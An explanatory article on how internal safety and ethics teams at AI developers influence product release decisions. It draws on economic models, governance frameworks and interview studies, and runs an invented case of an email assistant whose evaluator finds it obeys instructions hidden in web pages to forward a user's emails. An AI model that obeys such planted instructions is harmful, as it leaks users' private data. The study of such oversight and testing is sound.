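# Internal oversight teams at AI developers and their influence over product decisions

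## Oversight teams without command, and what they are asked to protect

Companies that build large AI systems employ people to protect values that product work tends to neglect, such as safety, fairness and privacy. They test models, review planned features, write rules for users and object when they see a problem, but they usually cannot order anyone to fix it. A *neglected objective* is a value that an organisation professes but does not reward in its main work, such as safety at a firm that earns its money from launches. An *oversight team* is a group of staff with a mandate to protect a neglected objective across many product groups that it does not command. Governments, banks and space agencies set up such teams long before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

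### A launch date and a worrying result

In an invented case, a developer plans to release an assistant that reads customers' email and buys things online for them. The product manager, who heads the engineers building it, has promised it to two large clients for 14 May. On 5 May an evaluator from a separate safety team finishes testing the assistant on web pages where she hid instructions to forward the customer's last ten emails to a stranger. The assistant obeys the instructions in 31 of 400 trials, compared with 9 for the previous version. She thinks two or three more weeks of training would lower that number. The product manager answers that few real web pages contain such instructions, and that he can add a confirmation box before each purchase. The box would not stop the assistant from forwarding emails. The evaluator and the product manager report, through different managers, to the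 same vice-president.

The product manager and the vice-president have *line authority*, which means they can give orders to the people who do the main work and must answer for its results. The product manager can tell his engineers to spend two weeks on the hidden instructions, and he must explain a missed date. The evaluator has a *mandate*, a task the company has assigned to her team, which is to test every release for dangerous behaviour and report what she finds. She can therefore take part in the discussion, but she can't give the engineers orders or make the final decision.

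What happens next depends on the company's rules for the *release decision*, the decision to make a model or feature available, whether to customers or only to the company's own staff. Under the loosest rules, the evaluator writes a memo that the vice-president doesn't have to read. A stricter company requires *sign-off*, an approval without which a release is not supposed to go ahead. But if nobody has written down what follows a refusal, the vice-president may allow the release as an exception or find someone else on the safety team who will sign. A *veto* prevents this. It is a refusal that stops the release unless a named higher body, such as the chief executive or a committee of the board, issues an *override*, a decision to proceed despite the objection.

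The vice-president may hold *formal authority* over the launch, which is the recognised right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, and it may belong to whoever has the information. A vice-president who has no time to read test logs and always follows the safety team's advice has in effect let the evaluator decide. The product manager has real authority instead if the only slide that reaches the vice-president is the product manager's.

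### Precarious values and where to house them

The sociologist Philip Selznick coined the phrase "precarious values", which Schlanger (2014), in *Offices of Goodness*, applies to the constraints under which an organisation must pursue its primary mission. In her example, the public wants the police to prevent crime and keep order without infringing anyone's civil rights. A force that neglects those rights can still look successful on its crime figures, which is roughly what makes the value precarious.

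Selznick wrote mainly about leaders. The publisher's page for his *Leadership in Administration* lists "the defense of critical values" among the requirements of sound leadership. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (2015) presents his view as that an organisation's economic goals are in continual tension with its values, and its leaders have to uphold both. On that reading, the vice-president cannot leave safety entirely to the evaluator and take responsibility only for the launch date.

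Schlanger, a law professor, considers how Congress can get a federal agency to respect a value that constrains the agency's mission. (She calls any such value "Goodness", and Adrian Vermeule pointed out in a 2013 Jotwell review of an early version of her article that the analysis doesn't depend on which value it is.) Congress can use supervision and incentives to make employees across the agency attend to the value, empower an outside body that cares more about it to play a larger part in the agency's affairs, or create an office for it inside the agency. An AI developer has similar choices. It could tie product managers' bonuses to safety results, let an outside testing organisation into the release process, employ its own evaluators, or do all three.

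Schlanger uses the term "Office of Goodness" for an office within an agency that gives a constraining value a home there. Her *Infiltrate the NSA* describes it as an internal governmental office whose mission is to constrain its agency. She had run one, the civil rights office at the US Department of Homeland Security. Vermeule stresses that such offices generally cannot dictate or countermand what the agency does, though they can consult, advise and report to outsiders, and may have the power to delay or clear a decision.

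An AI developer's oversight team closely resembles these offices, but an important difference is who can close it. Congress has often created these offices by statute, which an agency head cannot repeal. Where no law requires an oversight team, the executives who set it up can also close it.

An Office of Goodness also differs from a compliance department, which checks whether the organisation obeys existing rules. Schlanger's example is the US National Security Agency, which had hundreds of compliance staff when it opened a civil liberties office in January 2014 with a director and six others. The compliance staff checked whether surveillance programmes were lawful, and Schlanger wanted the new office to ask whether a lawful programme justified the loss of privacy. In the invented release, a compliance officer could pass the email assistant if no rule covered hidden instructions. The evaluator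 has to judge whether 31 failures in 400 are too many, and she has no statute to cite when the product manager disagrees.

Schlanger saw two ways for such an office to fail. Colleagues may exclude it, by leaving its staff off distribution lists or ignoring them in meetings. Or the office may suffer *capture*, which means it comes to share the priorities of those it oversees. (The term more often describes an industry's influence over its regulator, but Schlanger means influence by colleagues in the same organisation.) Preventing one failure can cause the other, since staff who attend every meeting also feel the most pressure to go along. Keeping the office separate is also risky. Shelterforce (2013), a magazine on community development, warned that organisations can protect their precarious values so heavily that they shut out challenge and change, and that an inner group with special autonomy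 can grow distant from both staff and board until people become suspicious of it.

### The three lines model

Companies have their own scheme for dividing this work, the *three lines model*, which separates the people who own a risk, the people who advise and challenge those owners, and the people who audit both. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), sets out the standard version. In the invented release, the product group is the "first line", which builds the assistant and must manage its risks. The evaluator's team is the "second line", which supplies expertise and questions the product group's judgement. An internal auditor, the "third line", might review the files on twenty past releases six months later, check whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results, and report to the board.

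The IIA's lines describe roles, and one team may hold more than one of them. Responsibility for a risk stays with the managers who run the work, however many specialists advise them. The IIA says these specialists are "never fully independent from management", even when their head reports directly to the board, because their advice is part of how management decides. It reserves full independence for internal audit, which answers to the board, has free access to people and records, and makes no management decisions.

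A veto is hard to place in this scheme. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) discusses a similar case, the legal department. He places lawyers in the second line if they only write opinions, and in the first if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies. By the same logic, an evaluator who can stop a launch owns part of the risk. The veto may well be worth having anyway, but somebody else should then check her work.

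The three lines of defence model is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He traces its early forms to bank supervision around 1999 and its spread to the aftermath of the 2007–08 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. The critics Schuett cites say that advisers sit too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show. The last criticism applies directly to an AI evaluator who gets the AI model, the logs and the launch plan from the group she is supposed to question.

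### Who does this work at an AI developer

Team names and responsibilities vary by company, and one team may do several of the jobs below. The right-hand column gives the sort of question each team might raise about the email assistant.

| Team | What it checks | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI or ethics | Discrimination, transparency, effects on people who never chose to use the product | Does it serve customers worse if they write in a dialect? |
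| Safety systems | How the model behaves in the product, and the filters and monitoring around it | How often does it obey instructions hidden in a web page? |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Abilities that could contribute to very large harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | Could the underlying model break into a company network unaided? |
| Trust and safety | Abuse by users, such as fraud and harassment, much of it visible only after launch | Can a swindler use it to write to thousands of victims? |
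| Product policy | What customers may use the product for, and whether features respect those limits | May it sign a contract in a customer's name? |

Researchers know a fair amount about these jobs, mostly from asking the people who do them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, a label that they stretch to cover fairness, privacy, safety and more. They found that the work had become more professional and more routine, while training and support from employers remained patchy. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies; two ran controlled experiments. So the literature is good on how the work feels from the inside and much thinner on what it changes. (Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a close view of the field and a stake in it.)

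Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, did ask what the work changes. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had set up review processes, documents and reusable tools but had trouble using these to change products, partly because they lacked authority over the products. The researchers call this *decoupling*, meaning that formal policies and offices exist but do not change what the organisation does. They interviewed only people on the ethics side, and product managers might remember some of the same disputes differently.

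Where such staff sit in the company also varies. A *central team* has its own head and staff, outside the product groups. OpenAI has created and later dissolved several such teams. *Embedded staff* sit in the group whose work they check, and usually report to it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises companies to separate the management of development from the management of testing, so that testers can correct course independently. The evaluator in the invented case has that separation below the level of the vice-president, to whom both chains of command report.

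An oversight team has a different job from a safety research group, though outsiders easily confuse the two, partly because the same person can do both jobs. Researchers produce methods, such as a training technique that makes a model less likely to obey hidden instructions, and may never look at a particular release. An oversight team applies those methods to a product that has a release date. Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely thought of themselves as responsible for managing risk, and he advised against giving them the second-line role. A company like this could employ many safety researchers and still have nobody responsible for raising concerns before a release.

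Unlike the evaluator, a board of directors has ample formal authority, including the power to replace the chief executive. But as Schuett notes, its outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Without an internal auditor or some other channel of their own, they may never hear of the 31 failures the evaluator knew about on 5 May.

A developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, is the natural place to find who owns a risk, who advises and who decides. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) commits signatories to describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility for such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve providers and gave nine of them 25% or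 less for defining who owns a risk. Microsoft scored highest, with 75%, for delegating risk ownership to designated senior executives. Anthropic got 50%. It had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the graders could not tell whether that officer owned the company's AI risks or only advised on them.

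## Why product goals win by default, and when a separate team helps

A developer can make someone responsible for every risk and still neglect safety, if it pays those people for launching products. Economists have studied this problem with small mathematical models in which everyone is competent and nobody means harm. The models leave out most of what goes on in a company, but a reader can check by hand how strongly pay, evidence and information affect a decision in them.

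### One engineer, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides his effort among several tasks when his employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a standardised test measures whether pupils have learned basic skills but not whether they have become more curious, so a bonus for test scores gives teachers a reason to stop encouraging curiosity. An engineer on the email assistant is in a similar position. His manager can count the features he finishes but can't easily tell how hard he looked for ways the assistant might cause harm.

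Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on either task takes the same effort from the worker, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes. They also assume that he will do some work for a flat salary, and that his work is worthless to the employer if he completely ignores the unmeasured task.

Suppose the engineer will happily work 40 hours a week and divide them however his manager asks. His work is worth $100 × √(L × S) a week to the company, where L and S are his weekly hours of launch work and safety work, so 20 hours of each are worth $2,000. If his total hours, T, exceed 40, the extra effort is as bad for him as losing (T − 40)² dollars.

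Now the company adds a bonus of 10 dollars for each hour's worth of launch work. The engineer works until a little more work costs him as much as it earns. That cost is 2(T − 40) dollars an hour, so he stops at 45 hours. He spends all 45 on launch work, because safety work is just as tiring and earns him nothing extra. The value of his work falls from 2,000 dollars to zero. A bonus of 1 dollar would also reduce the value to zero, since he would work 40.5 hours and still spend all of them on launches. The company does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure launch work perfectly.

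This total collapse depends on perfect substitution. Some engineers dislike shipping flawed work, and a launch bonus might only reduce the time they give to safety. For such cases (and ignoring the financial risk that a noisy measure puts on the worker), Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes down to:

best bonus = value of an extra launch hour − s × value of an extra safety hour

Here s is the number of safety hours the worker drops for each launch hour he adds. If a launch hour is worth 60 dollars, a safety hour is worth 80 and s is one half, the best bonus is 20 dollars. A company that ignored safety would pay 60. If a safety hour is worth 120 dollars, the best bonus is zero again. But s can be negative if doing one task makes the other less of a burden. A launch bonus then increases safety work, so the company should pay a larger one.

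The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from other industries. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees in effect kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. That fits the model, since a manager with a strong sales bonus could neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belonged to someone else. But this evidence is about how companies pay people, and it doesn't directly show that a bonus would have led those managers to neglect their restaurants.

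One remedy is to cut the bonus for launches. Another is to measure safety, starting with the evaluator's count of 31 failures in 400 trials. But if the company paid the product group to lower that number, the engineers might train the assistant on those 400 web pages and leave it just as vulnerable on others. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

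They also consider splitting the work into separate jobs. In a version with two identical workers and many small tasks, they prove that the employer should make only one person responsible for each task. One worker should get the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. The other should get the tasks that are easy to measure, and can safely have strong bonuses because that job has no unmeasured tasks to neglect. This is roughly the division between the evaluator and the product manager.

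A separate team helps only to the extent that safety work can be separated from product work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that an employer cannot always separate quality from output. The evaluator can test a finished assistant without the product manager's help. But the product manager decides whether the assistant may forward emails without asking the user, and he makes that safety decision while designing the feature. Even with a separate team, he still makes that decision, and his bonus still depends on the launch.

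### Why a neutral investigator may look at only one side

A company that creates a separate safety job must also decide what it wants from the person in it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why a company that wants a neutral investigator, who gathers evidence both for and against a release, may not get one if the investigator's reward depends on the decision.

Suppose the vice-president can choose a limited trial of the email assistant, a full release or a postponement. The trial is the default. Strong evidence of benefits to customers would justify a full release, and strong evidence of danger would justify a postponement. If both turn up, they offset each other and the trial remains the best choice. A search for either kind of evidence takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability x, which is 0.4 in this example.

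The company can't see how hard the investigator works, so it pays her a reward whenever the decision moves away from the trial. Rewarding her for the trial would be worse, because she could get that outcome by doing nothing. She earns the reward with probability 0.4 if she searches on one side only, and with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she searches on both, since exactly one search must then succeed.

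The second search raises her chance of a reward by only 0.08, or x(1 − 2x) in general, because what she finds may cancel what she already has. She won't make it unless the reward is at least 12.5 units. At that reward, her expected pay is 6 units for work that costs her 2. If x were 0.5, the second search would not improve her chances at all, and no reward of this kind would persuade her to make it.

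With two advocates, the company rewards the evaluator only for a postponement and the product manager only for a full release. Each earns the reward when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search, and it gives each an expected pay of 1 unit. The company therefore gets both searches for a third of what it would have to pay the neutral investigator.

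Advocates have a similar advantage when people can hide evidence. An investigator who has found strong evidence on both sides gets no reward for reporting all of it, but does get one if she leaves out one side. An advocate will also leave out whatever hurts her case, but her opponent has a reason to look for it. That protection is weak if the product manager has twenty engineers gathering evidence and the evaluator works alone.

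Few companies would pay an evaluator for each launch she delays, and doing so would probably be unwise. Her rewards are more likely to be professional pride and a reputation for catching problems. *Advocates* ties pay to the decision alone. *Partisan Advocates* also allows pay to depend on the information an agent provides, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

An adviser can behave like an advocate even when she shares the decision-maker's goal. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models this case with an adviser and a decision-maker who start with different beliefs. The further apart their beliefs are, the harder the adviser investigates, partly to persuade the decision-maker, and the less she reveals of what she finds. A company that hires an unusually worried evaluator can therefore expect more testing from her but a more selective report.

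Adding a second safety team may do less than it seems. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) found that a decision-maker never gains from consulting two experts instead of one if both lean the same way. The model assumes that each expert already knows everything relevant. Two safety teams that test for different dangers could still be worth having, because each would know something the other did not.

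At most AI developers, product managers already argue for launching, since their careers depend on it. If the company asks its evaluator to be neutral, there may be nobody to argue for delay. But if each side has an advocate, the company also needs a judge with no stake in either side. In the invented case, the judge is a vice-president who must answer for a missed launch date.

### Whose information decides

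Even an evaluator with excellent evidence needs the vice-president to act on it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked when a boss with the right to decide will follow a subordinate's advice. In their model, both investigate a set of projects that look alike at first, some so bad that neither would pick one blindly. The boss has probability E of learning which project suits the boss best, and the subordinate has probability e of learning which suits her best.

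An informed boss chooses for himself. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed adviser proposes, and if neither has learned anything, nothing happens. The adviser's proposal therefore decides the matter when the boss is uninformed and she is informed. In Aghion and Tirole's equations this outcome has the probability:

real authority of the adviser = (1 − E)e

Suppose the evaluator is informed with probability 0.8. A vice-president who rarely has time for test logs might be informed with probability 0.3, which makes the evaluator's real authority 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the vice-president is informed with probability 0.9, the evaluator's real authority falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, even though the evaluator's knowledge and job title and the company's rules are the same.

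The drop is larger in practice if the evaluator expects it. Aghion and Tirole show that an adviser investigates less when the boss is more likely to overrule her, and will keep working only until:

(1 − E)b = the cost to her of a little more effort

Here b is her gain when her own proposal wins. Suppose the total burden of her effort grows with the square of e, at a rate that makes her choose e = 0.8 when E is 0.3. When E is 0.9, she chooses an e of about 0.11, and her real authority falls to about 0.01. So if a vice-president checks everything personally, the evaluator may do very little checking.

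If the company gives the adviser the formal right to decide, her choice prevails whenever she is informed, which happens with probability e. She also has a stronger reason to become informed, because nobody can overrule her. (A veto gives an evaluator less authority, since she can stop a release but can't choose what happens instead.) The boss gets more effort from her but loses control. Aghion and Tirole predict that bosses will hand over decisions that matter little to them, or on which they trust the subordinate. Executives care a lot about launches, so by this reasoning an evaluator should not expect a veto just because she is well informed.

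The formula (1 − E)e also holds only if the two people's interests overlap enough for an uninformed boss to gain by following the advice. Suppose a delay saves the company 10 million dollars if the evaluator has found a serious fault, and costs it 5 million if she is being overcautious. The vice-president can't tell which it is. Following her advice gains the company 2.5 million on average if the chance of a serious fault is one half, but loses it 1.25 million if the chance is one quarter. Below the break-even chance of one third, a sensible vice-president ignores her, so she has no real authority however much she knows.

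Diverging interests also make an adviser less willing to share what she has. An evaluator who gives the vice-president her testing tools and raw logs makes it easier for the vice-president to investigate and then overrule her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she gains by sharing only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of b she can expect when the vice-president makes an informed choice. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, she is better off keeping the tools and logs to herself.

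Evidence that the vice-president can verify helps with this distrust. The count of 31 failures is easy to verify because someone else can rerun the 400 trials, but the evaluator's estimate that two or three weeks of training would help is much harder to check. Aghion and Tirole note that when some options would harm the boss, even an uninformed boss can withhold approval until the adviser provides evidence that rules those options out. A vice-president could likewise refuse the release until the product manager shows that the assistant resists hidden instructions, so that the evaluator no longer has to prove the assistant is unsafe.

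A record of past advice can also help. *A Theory of Advocates* considers a planner who repeatedly takes advice from someone with a known bias. As the planner learns how accurate the advice has been, the adviser has less reason to distort it.

Aghion and Tirole also found that bosses check less when they supervise too many people or must decide quickly. In their model this favours the adviser, but the model has only one adviser, and the email assistant has two. A hurried vice-president will tend to approve whichever proposal is already under consideration, which nine days before a promised launch is probably the product manager's.

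### Forgetting and ignoring

A product manager may also neglect safety because he never thinks of it. Vermeule, in his Jotwell review of Schlanger's article, explains this kind of neglect by limited attention. People decide with limited time, information and mental capacity, and groups can attend to only a few matters at once. A value outside an organisation's ordinary mission can therefore suffer without anyone having decided against it. Vermeule thinks that having someone in the room to represent the value can have a disproportionately large effect, even if that person has no power to compel anyone.

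This explains how an oversight team could matter without a veto or a favourable bonus scheme. Suppose the product manager had never heard of instructions hidden in web pages. The evaluator could describe the problem in two minutes at a planning meeting, and he might fix it while the design was still easy to change. She would have changed which problems he considered, even though her real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense could be close to zero, because he would be making the decision himself with full information.

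Vermeule adds that such offices may be helpless against "willful and deliberate abuse". A reminder doesn't help when a product manager has read the test results and wants to launch anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom's engineer, a less extreme case, means no harm and knows that safety work exists, but his bonus rewards something else. A colleague at the meeting can remind him about safety, but he will act differently only if his pay changes or somebody with power over the release steps in.

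If early conversations with an oversight team often change designs but its late objections rarely stop launches, the team is probably catching problems that product teams neglected and has little power over their deliberate choices. Outsiders who only count blocked releases would miss most of its influence, which comes through the early design changes.

### The case against a separate team

The same models can also be used to argue against separation. When Holmstrom and Milgrom give each task to one worker, the other worker has no financial reason to care about it. This does no harm in their model, because one person can do each task completely. But the people who build a product create many of the flaws that the safety team has to find, and they may become less careful once finding flaws is somebody else's job. Banks with chief risk officers took more derivative risk, which is some sign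 of this effect outside AI.

Whether a separate team is still worth having depends on how much less careful the builders become. Suppose engineers who check their own work leave 40 serious flaws in a year's releases, and a new evaluation team catches 70% of the flaws it receives. If the engineers stay as careful as before, 12 flaws reach customers. If they relax and leave 100 flaws, 30 reach customers, still fewer than the original 40. The company ends up worse off only if the engineers leave more than 133 flaws, over three times as many as before. That is possible if they stop checking altogether, but it seems unlikely to result from a modest shift in attitude.

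The company could keep the product group responsible for safety and have the separate team check its work. The product group would still have a reason to be careful, but two groups would share the same task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model this is wasteful, because the company exposes two people to the risk of an inaccurate measurement when one would do. But the model leaves out the value of a second check, which might easily be larger than the waste for a product that could do serious harm.

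An advocate may also object too often, even if she is sincere. The evaluator gains when she wins an argument for delay, and she doesn't lose a bonus when a harmless product ships late. People may blame her if she approves a release that later causes harm, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits customers missed during an unnecessary delay.

Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and the evaluator always objects to that one. If she also objects to one of the nine harmless releases, half of her objections are right, and with the gains and losses in the earlier example, the vice-president should listen to her. If she objects to all ten, only one objection in ten is right, and the vice-president cannot use her objections to identify the faulty release. The break-even point is one third, or two false alarms for every real one. If she raises more false alarms than that, a vice-president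 with no other information does better to ignore all her objections, including the correct one.

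## How staff without command win over product teams

The evaluator has to convince other people before she gets to the vice-president. Before she can object to a release, she has to learn that the product group is building the assistant, get a working copy and measure how often it fails. If she then wants the fault repaired, the product manager's engineers will have to do most of the work. At every step, the people she needs can stop her just by being too busy to help.

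Three interview studies asked staff at technology companies how they deal with having no command over product teams. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared what staff were doing with what they wished their employers would do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined why ethics work stalled. Ahlawat and colleagues treated setting up lasting procedures and changing products as separate questions.

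| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | People at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States; 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, plus about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 | Mostly current and former ethics staff, and four people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role |
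| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, from February to July 2023 | Engineers, product managers, researchers and others in the United States who worked on ethics at eight companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three in social media |

The interviews are between three and seven years old, so they describe an earlier period of the industry. They also include only people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their employers' lawyers. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs.

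### Finding the product and getting access to it

One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study belonged to a team that had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product. Every group in the company used AI, so the team had to look for work. Another participant, an applied researcher, relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems needed an audit. A product manager who tried to follow other groups' launch schedules found that some of them kept their release dates secret. People hired to write software or run experiments therefore spent a lot of time getting to know colleagues in other departments. Some ran workshops on well-known technology failures, partly to advertise what their team could do.

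Many groups kept poor records of their own models, so finding the right group was not always enough. Sometimes nobody still understood a whole model, because the people who built it had left. One ethics team couldn't connect to the version of a system that customers would use, so it wrote scripts to collect outputs from the product itself.

Ethics staff worked mostly with product groups that were interested and had time to spare. That is sensible for a small team, but the groups that volunteer are probably not the ones that most need checking. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, whom they call Siva, who had never felt a need to consult his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten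 product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from personal contacts are weak evidence, but they suggest that even a busy ethics team can be unknown to most of the people it is supposed to influence.

Companies also broke up these contacts by reorganising. An intern in the same study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier colleagues had tried.

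The stage at which ethics staff joined a project mattered a great deal. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study had good experiences when they joined at the design stage, but many teams came to them only after training a model and shortly before launching it. Any serious suggestion then meant a delay, and even friendly product managers said they had no time.

### Why measuring is easier than fixing

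Once they had access, ethics staff had considerable control over how to measure a problem. Companies often lacked the data on users' demographic groups that much academic research on fairness assumes is available. Some teams used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. A team at a social media company instead designed a simple measure of how much the service varied between users, regardless of group.

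Teams then tried to automate such measures. Some built them into their company's A/B testing platform, which tries a change on some users and compares the results with those of other users. Engineers would then see a fairness score beside the usual business figures without having to ask for it.

Getting a product group to fix what the measures found was much harder. Ahlawat and colleagues explain that measurement doesn't interfere with the group's goals, while a fix may take engineers' time, delay a launch or remove a feature. One participant, whose team had put a fairness measure into the testing platform, said that persuading people to act on it was harder. An applied scientist who joined a major launch to help reduce its harms learned that three months were left, and was then told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines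 and release procedures, so a lack of rules does not explain the remark.

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product group saw handling them as an exciting selling point and refused to reduce that ability at all. It kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. Participants also complained of quick patches that didn't fix the underlying problem. For example, one company introduced a list of blocked words before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

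Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, which can take two forms. A company may ignore its own policy, or its staff may carry out the policy faithfully while the products stay much the same. They expected AI ethics to suffer from the second form, partly because its results are hard to measure. When engineers tried a fairness toolkit, they asked for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give them one. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there.

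Better measurement has limited value when product teams rarely fix the faults an oversight team finds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an oversight team hears about 70% of risky features in time, gets access to 80% of those, correctly measures the fault in 90% of the ones it can access, and persuades the product team to repair 30% of the faults it measures. The company then repairs about 15% of its risky features (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3). Perfect measurement would raise that to only about 17%, while persuading the product team to repair 60% of measured faults would raise it to about 30%.

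But many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants did not want the final say. They thought their job was to provide good information, and that product managers knew more about costs and benefits to users. Even the scientist who had three months to work, and who was frustrated by the compromises, thought product managers should decide. However, as Aghion and Tirole's formula predicts, such an adviser has little real authority when the product manager already knows the product well and wants something different.

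### Three arguments that move a product group

Ethics staff had the most success when they could present a fix as something the company already wanted. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they did this by appealing to the law, product quality or a crisis.

Appealing to the law was the most effective of these arguments. One participant said that if a single lawyer called a change a legal requirement, this would override any disagreement among executives. Existing or expected laws also led some companies to set up whole teams, for example to document models or to make ad delivery fairer. But the argument doesn't apply to harms that no law covers. Some participants saw their teams move towards compliance and away from other work, such as explaining a model's decisions or giving users more control. One said that the team was now doing the right thing for the business but not for the people who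 would use its products.

Staff who cannot order a change can try to persuade a product team by presenting a harm as a defect in the product. A doctoral student in Ali and colleagues' study, who had worked at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She offered instead to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that. The argument suits faults that put off many customers, such as false or abusive output. It is much weaker when a harm affects few people. When an engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted to promote local civic content, the product team objected that such a small amount of content would not help it meet its main targets. Concern for the user's experience can even make things worse. A company that blocks every output containing certain words for minorities avoids some embarrassment, but it also removes those minorities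 from what its product shows.

During a crisis, such as a press scandal or a period of public unrest, companies worried more about what could go wrong, so ethics staff had more control over products and could act quickly. Some of the emergency work lasted, such as one engineer's method for telling types of sensitive content apart during high-risk periods, which grew into a broader project. But by the time a crisis starts, the harm has usually begun, and a problem that never reaches the news may never get this attention. Staff at different companies knew about certain faults in generative AI systems before release, but the companies did not prioritise fixing them until the faults were in the news. Some of the staff Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 tried to raise the same concern without a crisis by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news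 organisation, found out.

The evaluator could probably use all three arguments about the hidden instructions. The company's lawyers may worry about leaked emails, the two large clients won't want an assistant that leaks them, and a rival's scandal would make the danger vivid. She would have a harder time if the assistant served customers slightly worse when they wrote in a dialect. If no law clearly applied, few customers were affected and no newspaper had noticed, she could only say that it was unfair. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when there is no legal risk in the near future and a fix would badly hurt the product's results, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

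### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release and improve later. They mean a narrow kind of ethics work that succeeds where it helps with compliance, improves the product or ends a scandal, but has little power over other moral questions. The staff they interviewed did change products, sometimes substantially, but within limits that the business set.

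The staff also learned those limits, and some narrowed their requests in advance because they could predict what a product group would refuse. This makes influence hard to judge from the outside. If a product group accepts nine out of ten recommendations, the oversight team may be persuasive, or it may have stopped making recommendations that would fail. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a better record, a count of how often managers approve a change even though it pushes a bias measure past its threshold. The count would still miss anything nobody measures, but staff could not improve it just by asking for less.

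Staff who rely on persuasion also take a personal risk. Where no procedure requires an objection, raising one looks like a personal choice, and colleagues may hold it against them. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man they call Dave, who had started AI ethics work at his company and left partly because of this pressure. He expected that he would be the one to spot a serious problem close to launch and would in effect have to blow the whistle, with no protection if he did. Others said that employers judged people on launches and business figures, so an engineer who stopped to investigate a harm risked a promotion. Participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

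These accounts describe how risky the work felt, and Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of ethics staff with those of similar employees. Still, Rakova and colleagues heard similar accounts in 2019. More than half of their participants worked on responsible AI alone, a few described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Some who did the work as volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

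### Earning cooperation through menial work

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) suggests a way to win people over that depends less on argument. It compares two groups of safety staff at a large American research university. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones such as viruses and toxins. The two groups had similar training and legal duties. Both also had formal authority, since a laboratory needed an internal licence to work with either material. Researchers in 71 laboratories used both materials and dealt with both groups, so Huising could compare how the same people treated each.

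She followed the two groups' work over two years. For the first four months she spent five days a week with them, joining in as they collected waste and inspected laboratories. She also did 61 interviews and took notes on another 95 informal conversations.

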